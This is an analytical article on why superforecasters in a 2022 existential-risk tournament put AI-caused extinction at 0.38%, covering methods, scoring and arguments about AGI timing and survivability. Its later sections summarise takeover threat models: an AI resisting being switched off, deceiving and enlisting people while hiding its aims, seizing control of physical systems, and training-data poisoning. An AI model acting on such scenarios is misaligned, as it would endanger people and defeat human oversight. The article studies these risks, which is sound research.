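# Why superforecasters in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament put the risk of AI-caused extinction at 0.38%

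## How the tournament arrived at 0.38%

In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), 169 people estimated how likely various dangers were to kill a large part of humanity, or nearly all of it, by 2030, 2050 and 2100. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 and published the results in July 2023. About half were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate short-range predictions. The others were experts, mostly on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change.

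At the end of the tournament, the median superforecaster put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, while the median AI expert put it at 3%. The lower figure is interesting mainly because superforecasters have earned more trust as predictors than almost anyone. But they earned it on questions that resolve within a year or two, and nobody has a track record of predicting extinction.

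### Who took part

The term "superforecaster" comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team under the psychologist Philip Tetlock that competed in a US government forecasting tournament on world politics. After the first year, the project moved the most accurate 2% of its forecasters into teams of their own. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), Karger, the institute's research director, said they had excelled at questions such as who would win a foreign election, what gold would cost, and whether a country would see protests.

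Eighty-nine superforecasters and 80 experts joined the XPT. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reverses the two numbers, but she reports in the same write-up that 88 superforecasters answered the AI questions, so there cannot have been only 80.

The experts were a less strictly defined group. The institute wrote to academic labs, companies and think tanks, and more than 500 people applied. Two analysts sorted the applicants by publications and work history, and a third settled disagreements. Karger called the result a convenience sample, meaning that it contains whoever was willing to spend four months on the project and doesn't represent any wider population of experts. Only about 30 of the 80 were AI experts, so the 3% figure is based on 29 answers. About 42% of all the experts had attended a meetup of effective altruism, a movement in which worry about AI is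 common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. These figures come from the full report, and readers discussed them under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. Selection may have affected the superforecaster sample too. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong about these risks, which would leave the sample slightly more worried than superforecasters in general.

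### The questions and the four stages

The extinction question asked for the probability that AI would "cause human extinction or reduce the global population below 5,000" by each of the three dates. Of the roughly eight billion people alive in 2022, that would leave fewer than one in 1.6 million. The catastrophe question asked for the probability that AI would cause the deaths of more than 10% of humanity, or roughly 800 million people, within a five-year period. Karger said the team spent about six months on definitions because earlier estimates of "AI risk" had covered everything from annoyance to extinction.

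Under the tournament's wording, a future in which AI systems take permanent control and a few million people survive under their rule does not count as extinction. If the deaths come slowly enough, it does not count as catastrophe either. The philosopher Toby Ord's often-quoted 10% for AI covers any destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which is a broader category, so it cannot be compared directly with 0.38%.

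Participants worked through four stages. In the first, each person forecast without seeing anyone else's numbers. In the second, they joined teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts, and revised their forecasts. In the third, these teams merged into mixed ones. In the fourth, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could revise again. Participants gave reasons for their numbers at every stage, and the institute paid cash prizes to those whose comments their teammates voted most useful. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk, plus a random selection from 45 shorter-range ones.

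### The forecasts

The figures below are medians. All the AI forecasts come from 88 superforecasters and from 29 or 30 AI experts.

| Question | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
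| Extinction from nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.074% |
| Catastrophe from nuclear war | Superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 4% |
| Extinction from all causes | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

The 0.38% looks less like a dismissal of AI when compared with the other extinction estimates in the last column, because superforecasters rated no other single cause on the list as high. They thought nuclear war was about twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They placed nearly all of their 0.38% after 2050, while the experts placed more than a third of their 3% before then.

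A median is the middle answer, with half the group above and half below. It is useful here because participants' answers ranged across many orders of magnitude and some people entered exactly zero. In a group of 88, one person answering 30% would raise the average by a third of a percentage point, which is almost as large as the median itself. A geometric mean is the usual remedy for numbers that spread so widely, but it becomes zero if anyone enters zero. The median resists both kinds of outlier, but it also hides them. It need not match anyone's view either, because with 88 answers it lies halfway between the 44th and the 45th. Some superforecasters thought the risk was thousands of times smaller than the person next to them in the ranking of concern would have guessed.

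Superforecasters gave AI high priority even though they thought it unlikely to cause extinction. In surveys before and after the tournament, the institute asked participants how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to avoid existential risks, assign 100 new researchers, and split $50 billion if the world were spending nothing on such risks. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share on all three questions, except that superforecasters gave more of the $50 billion to nuclear risk in the later survey. The first two questions concern additions to what the world already spends, so superforecasters most likely saw AI as neglected, even if they would not have made it the largest item in a budget drawn up from nothing.

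### Reciprocal scoring

Forecasting tournaments normally pay people according to what happens, using a proper scoring rule, under which forecasters do best on average by reporting what they believe. The standard example is the Brier score, which penalizes a forecast by its squared distance from the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes the probability is *p* and reports *q* has an expected penalty of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*), which is smallest when *q* equals *p*.

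Accuracy bonuses don't work for extinction by 2100, because nobody will wait 78 years for a bonus and nobody could collect one if the event occurred. Scoring also barely distinguishes between small probabilities. If the true probability were 0.38%, a forecaster who said 3% would expect to score only about 0.0007 points worse, on a scale from 0 to 1, than one who said 0.38%. Before the tournament began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had noted in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that feedback on such long-run questions comes slowly and that good short-term stand-ins for the outcome are hard to find.

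The XPT's answer was reciprocal scoring, which pays forecasters for predicting other forecasters. It went like this:

1. Each participant gave a personal probability for, say, extinction from AI by 2100.
2. The same participant predicted what the superforecasters would say and what the experts would say, without seeing either group's answers.
3. The institute compared those predictions with what the groups did say, and rewarded the people who came closest.

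The idea is that if the target group tends to reason its way towards the truth, the best way to guess its answer is to work out the truth oneself. The method therefore depends on the target. Karger pointed out that a sensible person asked to predict the answer of a random passer-by in New York might just say 50%. There is some evidence that the method works with better targets. Karger described an experiment in which three groups of 500 members of the public answered short-range questions. One group had no incentive, the second earned money for accuracy against real outcomes, and the third earned money for matching superforecasters. The two paid groups did about equally well, and both beat the unpaid one. The experiment did not test whether the same holds for questions about 2100.

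The 0.38% is the median of the superforecasters' own beliefs, stated in the first step, and Karger describes those beliefs as unincentivised. The rewards in the third step applied to predictions of other people's answers. Hadshar lists incentives among the XPT's advantages over ordinary surveys, which is fair to the design as a whole but overstates the role of incentives in producing the 0.38%.

Participants who did best at reciprocal scoring, which tested how well they predicted other people's forecasts, were less worried than the rest. Among the top fifth of superforecasters (16 people), the median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. The median for the top fifth of AI experts (only five people) was 0.24%. If people who are better at predicting others' forecasts are also better at predicting events, 0.38% is too high.

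That "if" carries a lot. Superforecasters outscored experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters; the two groups did about equally well at predicting experts. Superforecasters are a small community who have spent years discussing forecasts with one another, and knowing one's friends' opinions is a different skill from knowing the future. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, the peer-reviewed account of the tournament, found that the people most worried about AI overestimated how worried others were. An error of that kind costs points whether or not AI is dangerous. And an ordinary test of accuracy does not show the same pattern: once 38 of the shorter-range questions had known answers, the institute found no correlation between accuracy on them and beliefs about existential risk, as it reports in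 *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*

### How far to trust the digits

Estimates of very small probabilities depend on how the question is asked. The institute put similar questions to several hundred members of the public, whose median for extinction from AI by 2100 was 2%, between the superforecasters' figure and the experts'. It then showed the same people a list of rare events with their known probabilities, such as death by lightning, and asked again. The median fell to 1 in 30 million. Part of that drop may be due to people choosing the lowest number they are shown. When the institute removed the rarest events from the list, several respondents picked the lowest number that remained.

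As of Karger's 2024 interview, the institute had not tried this on superforecasters. Their answers would probably shift less than the public's, because they handle probabilities far more often. But the public's answer moved by a factor of 600,000, and a factor of just ten would turn 0.38% into 0.04%. It seems safer to treat the figure as "well under 1%" than to rely on its second decimal place.

Some participants also complained about the tournament, though these are anecdotes from people who chose to comment online. One said the organisers had wrongly counted them as a superforecaster, and that only about a third of their group joined the discussion. Another remembered forecasters giving an event a higher probability by 2030 than by 2050, which is impossible. In a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement, a participant recalled spending 90 minutes on a single pandemic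 forecast, then finding that most other people's notes looked hastily written. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and compared others to "two 10-year-olds arguing about something they didn't really understand". He replied that any survey of busy people is open to this criticism, and that these participants had done more work than those in any earlier study of these risks.

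Seventy-two superforecasters and 39 experts completed all four stages. About a fifth of the superforecasters and about half of the experts dropped out. The AI medians include answers from 88 superforecasters, so at least 16 of those answers came from people who dropped out. Karger doubted that the dropout distorted the final numbers much, because those who stayed hardly changed their minds.

Outside reviewers raised somewhat different concerns in *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) and a second evaluation, published a few days later. Both were published by The Unjournal, which commissions public reviews of research. According to *Deep Analysis*, an AI-written comparison of the reviews with the later journal article, the reviewers asked whether the choice of experts was reasonable, whether dropout had biased the results, and whether showing participants a list of earlier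 forecasts had influenced their answers. Most of the earlier forecasts were around 5%, so any such influence would have raised the superforecasters' estimates. None of the quoted criticisms concerns the superforecasters' credentials, so the complaint that they were loosely selected still rests on anecdote. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate on the 38 resolved questions. That is a respectable result for generalists, but it does not show the superior accuracy that the name "superforecaster" suggests.

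### What a team rationale can show

Most of the evidence on why the superforecasters answered as they did comes from team rationales, which are each team's written summary of its members' arguments for higher and lower forecasts. Hadshar sorted the arguments on AI under six headings: whether sufficiently advanced AI would arrive in time, have any plausible means of killing so many people, have an incentive to do so, emerge suddenly, or have goals that conflict with human ones, and whether people would give it power.

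These documents are good evidence that somebody made an argument, but much weaker evidence that the argument produced the number. A rationale does not weight its arguments or record, for example, that hearing about remote islands moved one forecaster from 1% to 0.2%. Because the later teams mixed superforecasters with experts, a sceptical argument may have come from an expert. Each team also condensed its material, and the institute's analysts, who had more than five million words to work through, then condensed it again. Karger warned that the published summaries reflect the researchers' own understanding of the debate.

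The superforecasters' median forecast for extinction from AI was already 0.5% in the first stage, before any team had met. Four months of argument lowered it to 0.38%. The reasons for the low forecast were therefore mostly in place before the discussion started, and forecasters may have come up with some of the reasons in the rationales afterwards, to justify a judgment they had already made.

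## Doubts that AI would become powerful enough

Some teams thought AI was unlikely to cause extinction by 2100 because AI capable of it might not exist by then. One argued that killing people on such a scale would probably take artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most human work, and that many experts did not expect existing methods to produce it. Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* collects these arguments and the teams' replies.

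### The arguments about timing

Many of the arguments concerned scaling, which means training larger models on more data with more computing power. Sceptics expected scaling to stop yielding gains before it produced AGI. One team called existing research "a dead end for AGI". Another thought AGI would need at least one more breakthrough, and that nobody could predict when it would come. A third pointed out that technologies often improve along an S-shaped curve, and that people on the steep part can't tell where it will flatten. Forecasters also argued that most human behaviour leaves no digital record for a model to learn from, and that the last stretch before AGI might be the slowest, because with driverless cars the first 90% of the problem had taken about 10% of the work.

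Superforecasters also doubted that investment could keep growing at its recent pace. One team reasoned that if it did, spending on training would exceed the entire budgets of the biggest companies by 2023 or 2024. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the superforecasters' expectations with those of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Superforecasters expected training spending to grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and Epoch by 34% to 91%. Over ten years, the superforecasters' rates would multiply spending by two or three, and Epoch's by 19 to 660.

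Other forecasters replied that AI had improved quickly for a decade with no clear sign of slowing, and that AGI could arrive this century even if some bottlenecks remained. They cited Gato, a DeepMind model that handled many kinds of task, as evidence that a single system could be general. If nobody can say when a breakthrough will come, it might come soon, so the argument about breakthroughs supports a wide range of dates rather than a late one.

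One team expected attacks to slow the development of AGI and sometimes reverse it. Attackers could corrupt the huge data sets that models learn from or sabotage the server farms that run them. The team thought the likely attackers included governments, protesters and rival AI systems. The same argument would seem to imply that no widely used software could succeed, since attackers target all of it. It also isn't obvious that a powerful system becomes less dangerous if criminals can hijack it.

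Several teams also noted that people had been predicting human-like AI for about 75 years and had usually been too optimistic. Their most common example was the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose predictions for 2019 had largely not come true. Some also thought that forecasts on Metaculus, a public forecasting website, leaned towards early dates. Their teammates answered that recent systems had reached milestones sooner than expected, and that the Metaculus date for a weak form of AGI had moved six years closer during 2022.

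Kurzweil's record is a poor test of the whole field, because he became famous for unusually bold predictions. Surveys of ordinary AI researchers are a better test, and 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts, finds that these researchers have tended to expect progress later than it came. Missed dates matter more for a forecast about 2030 than for one about 2100. If someone predicted AGI by 2000 and it arrived 60 years late, it would still arrive well within the tournament's period.

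### Passing tests and transforming the economy

The tournament and the survey that followed it used several definitions of powerful AI, and the answers depended heavily on the definition. The survey ran from November 2022 to February 2023 and, unlike the tournament, offered no rewards for accuracy. All figures below are medians.

| Forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
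| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |
| Year in which "advanced AI" arrives | 2060 | 2046 |
| AGI by 2070 (survey) | 13% | 20% |
| Transformative AI by 2070 (survey) | 3.8% | 15% |

Bostrom is a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines. About 30 superforecasters and only five AI experts answered the questions about him, while 78 superforecasters and 23 AI experts answered the survey.

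"Advanced AI" meant a single system that could pass as human in a two-hour conversation with judges trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of the kind used in job interviews, and learn the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* from no more than 100 hours of play. A system could meet this definition without having any effect on the economy. One team worried that a capable system might fail to qualify because nobody had tested it on the game.

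The survey set a higher bar, defining AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour, or that brought about an equally profound transformation. It counted AI as transformative if world output in some year exceeded its previous peak by more than 15%. An economy growing 15% a year doubles in about five years.

The superforecasters thought AI had an even chance of passing the four tests by 2060, but only a 13% chance of replacing human labour by 2070, and less than a 4% chance of producing explosive growth. They were much more doubtful that AI would transform the economy than that it would become clever. The Bostrom forecasts also suggest this, since a straight line between the answers for 2050 and 2100 gives about 42% for 2070, three times the survey's figure for AGI.

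Limits on computing power don't account for the difference either. Hadshar put the superforecasters' expectations about hardware and spending into a model by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who estimated when somebody could afford to train a transformative AI system. Even with these cautious inputs, the model gave roughly a 35% chance of transformative AI by 2070, about nine times what the superforecasters said when asked directly. The comparison is inexact because Cotra's definition of transformative differs from the survey's, and the calculation kept Cotra's assumptions about how much computing power such a system would need.

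These answers were not very consistent. The superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance of growth above 15% by 2070 but only 3% by 2100, when the later figure should be at least as high because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. About 38% of them agreed that AGI would arise within 50 years, although only 26% had put its probability by 2070 at 50% or more. ChatGPT came out while the survey was open, which may have added to the inconsistency.

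The economic definitions may also be the wrong ones for judging extinction risk. An AI system could help design a pathogen or break into a weapons network without first raising world output by 15%. A forecaster who doubted that AI would cause such growth would therefore need another reason to be equally sceptical that it would be dangerous.

### How much of the low figure comes from timing

The survey makes it possible to estimate how much these doubts contributed. The superforecasters who took it had given a median forecast of 0.225% for extinction from AI by 2100 in the tournament, compared with 0.38% for all the tournament's superforecasters. When asked in the survey to assume AGI by 2070, they gave a median of 1%.

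The overall risk should equal the risk in worlds with AGI by 2070 plus the risk in worlds without it, each weighted by how likely those worlds are. A 13% chance of AGI times a 1% risk gives 0.13%. That leaves about 0.1 percentage points of the 0.225% forecast for worlds without AGI by 2070, where AGI might still arrive later or less general systems might cause a disaster. On these numbers, a superforecaster who became certain of AGI by 2070 would raise the forecast to 1%, a little more than fourfold.

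The AI experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% on the same assumption. Their estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before both groups assumed AGI and six times afterwards, so most of the disagreement remained. If the superforecasters had replaced their 13% chance of AGI with the experts' 20% but kept their own view of the danger, their 0.225% would have become about 0.29%. Keeping their 13% but accepting the experts' view of the danger would have raised it to about 1.65%.

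This arithmetic is rough, because the product of two medians can differ from the median of the products. Suppose three forecasters put the chance of AGI at 1%, 13% and 60%, and the risk given AGI at 1%, 0.1% and 5%, respectively. The medians, 13% and 1%, multiply to 0.13%, but the median of the three forecasters' individual products is 0.013%.

A more serious problem is that the survey question doesn't mention AI as the cause of extinction. Hadshar quotes it as "What is the probability of human extinction by [2100/2200]?", after the instruction to assume AGI by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from all causes was 1%, and the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement gives 6% for all experts. Both figures match the answers given on the assumption of AGI, so if respondents took the question literally, assuming AGI made no difference to their estimates. Hadshar treats the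 answers as forecasts of extinction from AI, and the fourfold increase depends on that reading. Respondents may well have read the question that way, since they had just spent months discussing AI risk.

When respondents estimated the risk of extinction by 2200 instead of 2100, the superforecasters' median rose from 1% to 3% and the AI experts' from 6% to 7%, which narrowed the gap between the groups from sixfold to a little over twofold. Some of the increase could come from other dangers during the extra century. But if most of it concerns AI, the superforecasters expected a long delay between AGI and any extinction it might cause. Disagreement about how quickly the danger would follow AGI could therefore explain a good deal more of the low figure than disagreement about when AGI will arrive, which explains little of it.

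80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024), a summary of the interview with Karger, also reports that both groups thought "powerful" AI was likely. They disagreed mostly about what such AI would do.

### How the doubts have fared since 2022

By mid-2025, the Forecasting Research Institute could check some of the shorter-range forecasts about AI. The table shows the institute's figures for the average probability each group had assigned to what happened.

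| Result | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal performance at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average of the four | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups expected too little progress, and the superforecasters did worse on all four questions. The same improvement in language models lies behind all four errors, so they are not independent. The two groups were still equally accurate overall, partly because the superforecasters' scepticism about technology made them more accurate on other questions. For example, their median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $4.50 a kilogram, while the experts' was $3.50 and the actual cost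 was $7.50.

The results count more directly against the argument that existing trends could not last. Individual forecasters failed to beat a simple formula that extended each trend. The median forecast was much more accurate than the typical individual's, but it did no better than the formula either. Many of the questions were about things that change slowly, which makes trends easy to extend. Even so, forecasters who expected AI's recent progress to slow needed evidence of a coming slowdown, and the record gives little reason to think they had it.

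Since accuracy on these questions was unrelated to beliefs about extinction, none of this shows directly that 0.38% was too low.

By 2026, superforecasters no longer expected AGI to arrive later than experts did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the eighth wave of its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of experts, superforecasters and the public. In April and May 2026, the median superforecaster and the median expert each gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. Assuming that happens, the superforecasters' median forecast for the year was 2047 and the experts' was 2050.

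The panel's definition required AI to outperform 90% of professionals on nearly all the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical job, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The superforecasters' combined answers imply about a 40% chance of such AI by 2047, compared with 13% by 2070 in the earlier survey. Part of the increase may come from leaving out physical work, and the panel did not consist of the same people. But superforecasters within the panel also raised their expectations of AI's effect on society by 2040 between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, by about twice as much as the experts did.

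Superforecasters may still be underestimating the pace of AI progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who also takes part in LEAP, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. Todd himself had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. His forecast was higher than most panellists', but AI reached 94% by September. Todd chose which predictions to revisit, so his review is less systematic than the institute's report, though he included several of his own mistakes.

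The largest surprise was in mathematics. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous problems, each with a million-dollar prize. Todd wrote in October 2026 that AI seemed to have solved one the month before, 14 years before that date, though formal validation could take several years. AI systems now solve research problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

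The doubts about AI's economic effects have held up better. As Todd notes, AI has not yet had large effects on GDP or employment, and most forecasters had not expected it to by now. Nothing so far contradicts the superforecasters' forecast of a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by 2070, but 2070 is more than four decades away.

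## Why killing almost everyone seemed unlikely, even with powerful AI

Most superforecasters expected powerful AI by 2100 but doubted that it would kill nearly everyone. The team rationales give several reasons: nothing has ever wiped out humanity, people live in too many places, AI would gain little by killing them all, and people would keep dangerous systems under control or, failing that, fight back. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) describes a follow-up study that explored many of these arguments in more detail. In April and May 2023, 11 sceptics about AI risk, nine of them superforecasters, debated 11 people who were much more worried.

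### Humanity's record of survival

One team thought the killing of nearly all humans was very unlikely under "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate", which is how often such events have happened before. Forecasters use base rates as starting estimates. The rationales that Hadshar quotes don't include a figure for this base rate.

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) calculates upper limits on the risk of extinction from natural dangers, based on *Homo sapiens* having existed for at least 200,000 years. If the annual risk μ is constant, the probability of surviving for *t* years is e^(−μ*t*). An annual risk of 1 in 14,000 would leave about a one-in-a-million chance of lasting 200,000 years, so the true risk is almost certainly lower. A risk of 1 in 87,000 would leave a one-in-ten chance, so the true risk is probably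 lower than that too. Counting from the origin of the genus *Homo*, about two million years ago, lowers the second limit to 1 in 870,000. Over the 78 years from the tournament to 2100, the three limits amount to extinction risks of about 0.56%, 0.09% and 0.009%.

The superforecasters' median for extinction from natural causes by 2100 was 0.0043%, below even the tightest of these limits, and the experts' was almost identical. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that this was one of his favourite findings because it showed that experts did not simply give higher numbers for everything. The two groups disagreed about newer dangers, which lack the long historical record of natural ones. Experts put the risk of extinction from nuclear war at 0.5% and superforecasters put it at 0.074%, a gap nearly as wide as the one over AI.

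The survival record is weak evidence about AI risk, because the limits apply only to risks that have stayed constant or fallen over human history. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues illustrate this with the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis, when President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war between one in three and even. If only one nuclear war in a thousand caused extinction, the extinction risk that year was more than four times their loosest limit. Applying their method to the 77 years between the first atomic bombs and the tournament gives a one-in-ten limit of about 3% a year, which rules out very little. Even the limit on natural risks may be too low. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins, 2025) cites a warning that it ignores how old threats might interact with the weak points of modern civilisation.

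The worried participants in the follow-up had a different precedent in mind, which was that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often led to the extinction of less intelligent ones, as happened to large mammals on most continents after humans reached them. But many species survived the arrival of humans, and one worried participant lowered their forecast after learning more about how often extinction had followed. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*, the sceptics tended to start from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly.

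Neither precedent fits AI closely, and the choice between them largely determines a forecast's starting estimate. But the superforecasters can't have relied on the survival record alone, because they thought AI was almost 90 times as likely to end humanity by 2100 as all natural causes combined.

### People in remote places

One team said that perhaps the most common argument against extinction was the difficulty of killing all but 5,000 people. Another pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that uncontacted peoples, who don't depend on the rest of civilisation, number about ten thousand. A sceptic in the follow-up estimated that more than seven million people live at subsistence level in rural Papua New Guinea. A disaster that killed 99.99% of humanity would still leave about 800,000 people alive.

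One team went further and wrote that a single uncontacted tribe would be enough for humanity to survive. That may be true, but the tournament defined extinction as a population below 5,000, so it would still have counted humanity as extinct if only a tribe of a few hundred survived.

Forecasters on the other side expected AGI to develop technologies that nobody had thought of yet. In the follow-up, worried participants argued that a far more capable AI could first change the world so that fewer people lived out of its reach. They also thought that people's failure to imagine how it would succeed was weak evidence that it couldn't.

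In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the policy research organisation RAND, describes how he and two colleagues tested the hypothesis that humans are too adaptable, numerous and dispersed for AI to wipe them out. They looked for ways it could be wrong and concluded that extinction would be very hard to bring about, but that they couldn't rule it out. An AI would need to adopt extinction as a goal, gain control of the necessary physical systems, and persuade people to help it and hide what it was doing. It would also have to keep operating after society collapsed so that it could reach the last survivors.

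The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replies that an AI that had taken control would be in no hurry to kill everyone, since people would be unlikely to regain control. This is a good answer to the claim that extinction is impossible, but it is less useful against a forecast for 2100. An AI could rule for centuries before killing the last few thousand people, and the superforecasters' low number would still have been right.

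### How much the logistics explain

The forecasts of catastrophe, in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, show roughly how much these difficulties mattered. The population could not fall from eight billion to 5,000 by 2100 without at least one five-year period that deadly, so dividing the probability of extinction by the probability of catastrophe gives the chance that a catastrophe would end in extinction. In the table, "top fifth" means the fifth of participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts.

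| Forecast | Catastrophe | Extinction | Extinction ÷ catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI by 2100, superforecasters | 2.13% | 0.38% | 18% |
| AI by 2100, AI experts | 12% | 3% | 25% |
| Nuclear war by 2100, superforecasters | 4% | 0.074% | 2% |
| AI by 2050, superforecasters | 0.73% | 0.03% | 4% |
| AI by 2050, AI experts | 5% | 1.1% | 22% |
| AI by 2100, top fifth of superforecasters | 1.82% | 0.088% | 5% |
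| AI by 2100, top fifth of AI experts | 3% | 0.24% | 8% |

The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was about ten times as likely to end in extinction as a nuclear catastrophe. They evidently believed that AI might overcome the obstacles that would keep a nuclear war from killing everyone.

The experts' 3% forecast for extinction by 2100 was about eight times the superforecasters' 0.38%, mostly because the experts thought a catastrophe was more likely. They put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 12%, about 5.6 times the superforecasters' figure, and the chance that a catastrophe would become extinction at 25%, only about 1.4 times the superforecasters' figure. Accepting the experts' 25% would have raised the superforecasters' extinction forecast to 0.53%, while accepting their 12% would have raised it to about 2.1%. Even if the superforecasters had thought every AI catastrophe would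 end in extinction, their forecast would have been 2.13%, still below the experts' 3%. The logistics of killing almost everyone made both groups' extinction forecasts much lower than their catastrophe forecasts, but explain little of the disagreement between the groups.

For 2050, the experts' extinction forecast was about 37 times the superforecasters'. The experts thought an AI catastrophe, meaning the death of at least a tenth of humanity, was about seven times as likely, and their forecasts implied that such a catastrophe was about five times as likely to lead to extinction. The superforecasters seem to have thought that AI would need much longer to become capable of killing everyone than of killing a tenth of humanity. The top fifth of superforecasters thought a catastrophe almost as likely as the rest did, and differed mainly in thinking it less likely to lead to extinction, though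 that group had only 16 members.

The follow-up gives a partial check. The worried participants' median was 32% for AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, against the sceptics' 1%. For existential catastrophe, which in that study meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, the final medians were 20% and 0.12%. Dividing the second pair of figures by the first, as before, gives 63% and 12%, so the groups differed by a factor of about five on whether mass death would lead to existential catastrophe. That gap is larger than in the tournament, but much smaller than the 32-fold disagreement about whether the mass death would occur. Rosenberg and colleagues likewise concluded that the dispute was about more than whether a few people would survive.

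Dividing medians can mislead, as multiplying them can, because the middle answers to two questions may come from different people. The tournament never directly asked how likely a catastrophe was to end in extinction, so the difference between 18% and 25% may not be real. The fivefold difference over catastrophe doesn't have this problem, because it compares answers to a single question. The timing of AGI explains little of that difference, so most of it probably comes from disagreement about what AI would do and whether people could stop it.

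### Whether AI would have a reason

Several teams doubted that AI would have any reason to kill everyone. One thought that an AI interested in human affairs would more likely control people than destroy them, because they could be useful. Another compared people in remote places to raccoons and argued that they would pose too little threat to give an AGI a reason to exterminate them. A third discussed the "paperclip maximizer", an imaginary AI that turns everything it can into paperclips, and doubted that even this AI would search every small island for the material in human bodies. One team also asked why AI would limit itself to Earth when space contains far more resources.

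Others answered that AI could be deadly without being hostile. An AI can't achieve its goal, whatever that is, if people switch it off, so it may have a reason to stop them. One team's AI expert thought the resulting struggle would probably be catastrophic. Teams also suggested that AI could kill people as a side effect of using up resources they need, changing the environment to suit computers, or fighting other AI systems.

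The comparison with raccoons is a good reason to doubt that an AI would exterminate people deliberately, but a weak reason to doubt that it would kill them as a side effect. People have driven many species to extinction without trying to, often by destroying their habitat. Even a village too remote to be worth attacking depends on the same atmosphere as everyone else. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins likewise describe an AI that alters the Earth's environment on a large scale because it is indifferent to human survival.

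Vermeer, by contrast, concluded that extinction could not happen by accident through any of the routes his team studied, which were nuclear weapons, disease and climate change. But the argument about side effects usually depends on an AI powerful enough to remake much of the planet. A forecaster who doubts that AI will become that powerful by 2100 can reasonably give side effects little weight. Timing is also a problem for the argument about space, because any AI built this century will probably start on Earth and need materials from Earth to leave it.

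### Whether people could fight back

One team imagined an AGI that had decided to kill all humans and was trying to gain control of mines, chip supplies and robot factories. The team expected people to notice and attack the AGI, and named the armed forces of the United States, Russia, China, India, Israel and Pakistan among the possible attackers. Other forecasters thought AI would help defenders as well as attackers, or that some AGIs would keep others in check. In the follow-up, a sceptic whom the institute calls James compared humanity to an immune system, in that people would respond if AI did something bad, and their response would make something much worse less likely.

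These defences work best against a slow, visible attack. Some forecasters feared that AI might improve itself too quickly for people to respond, and according to Vermeer, a successful attacker would need the ability to enlist and deceive people. Armed forces may also add to the danger by relying more on AI. One team noted that they have a reason to do so, because they want to decide faster how to respond to a suspected nuclear attack.

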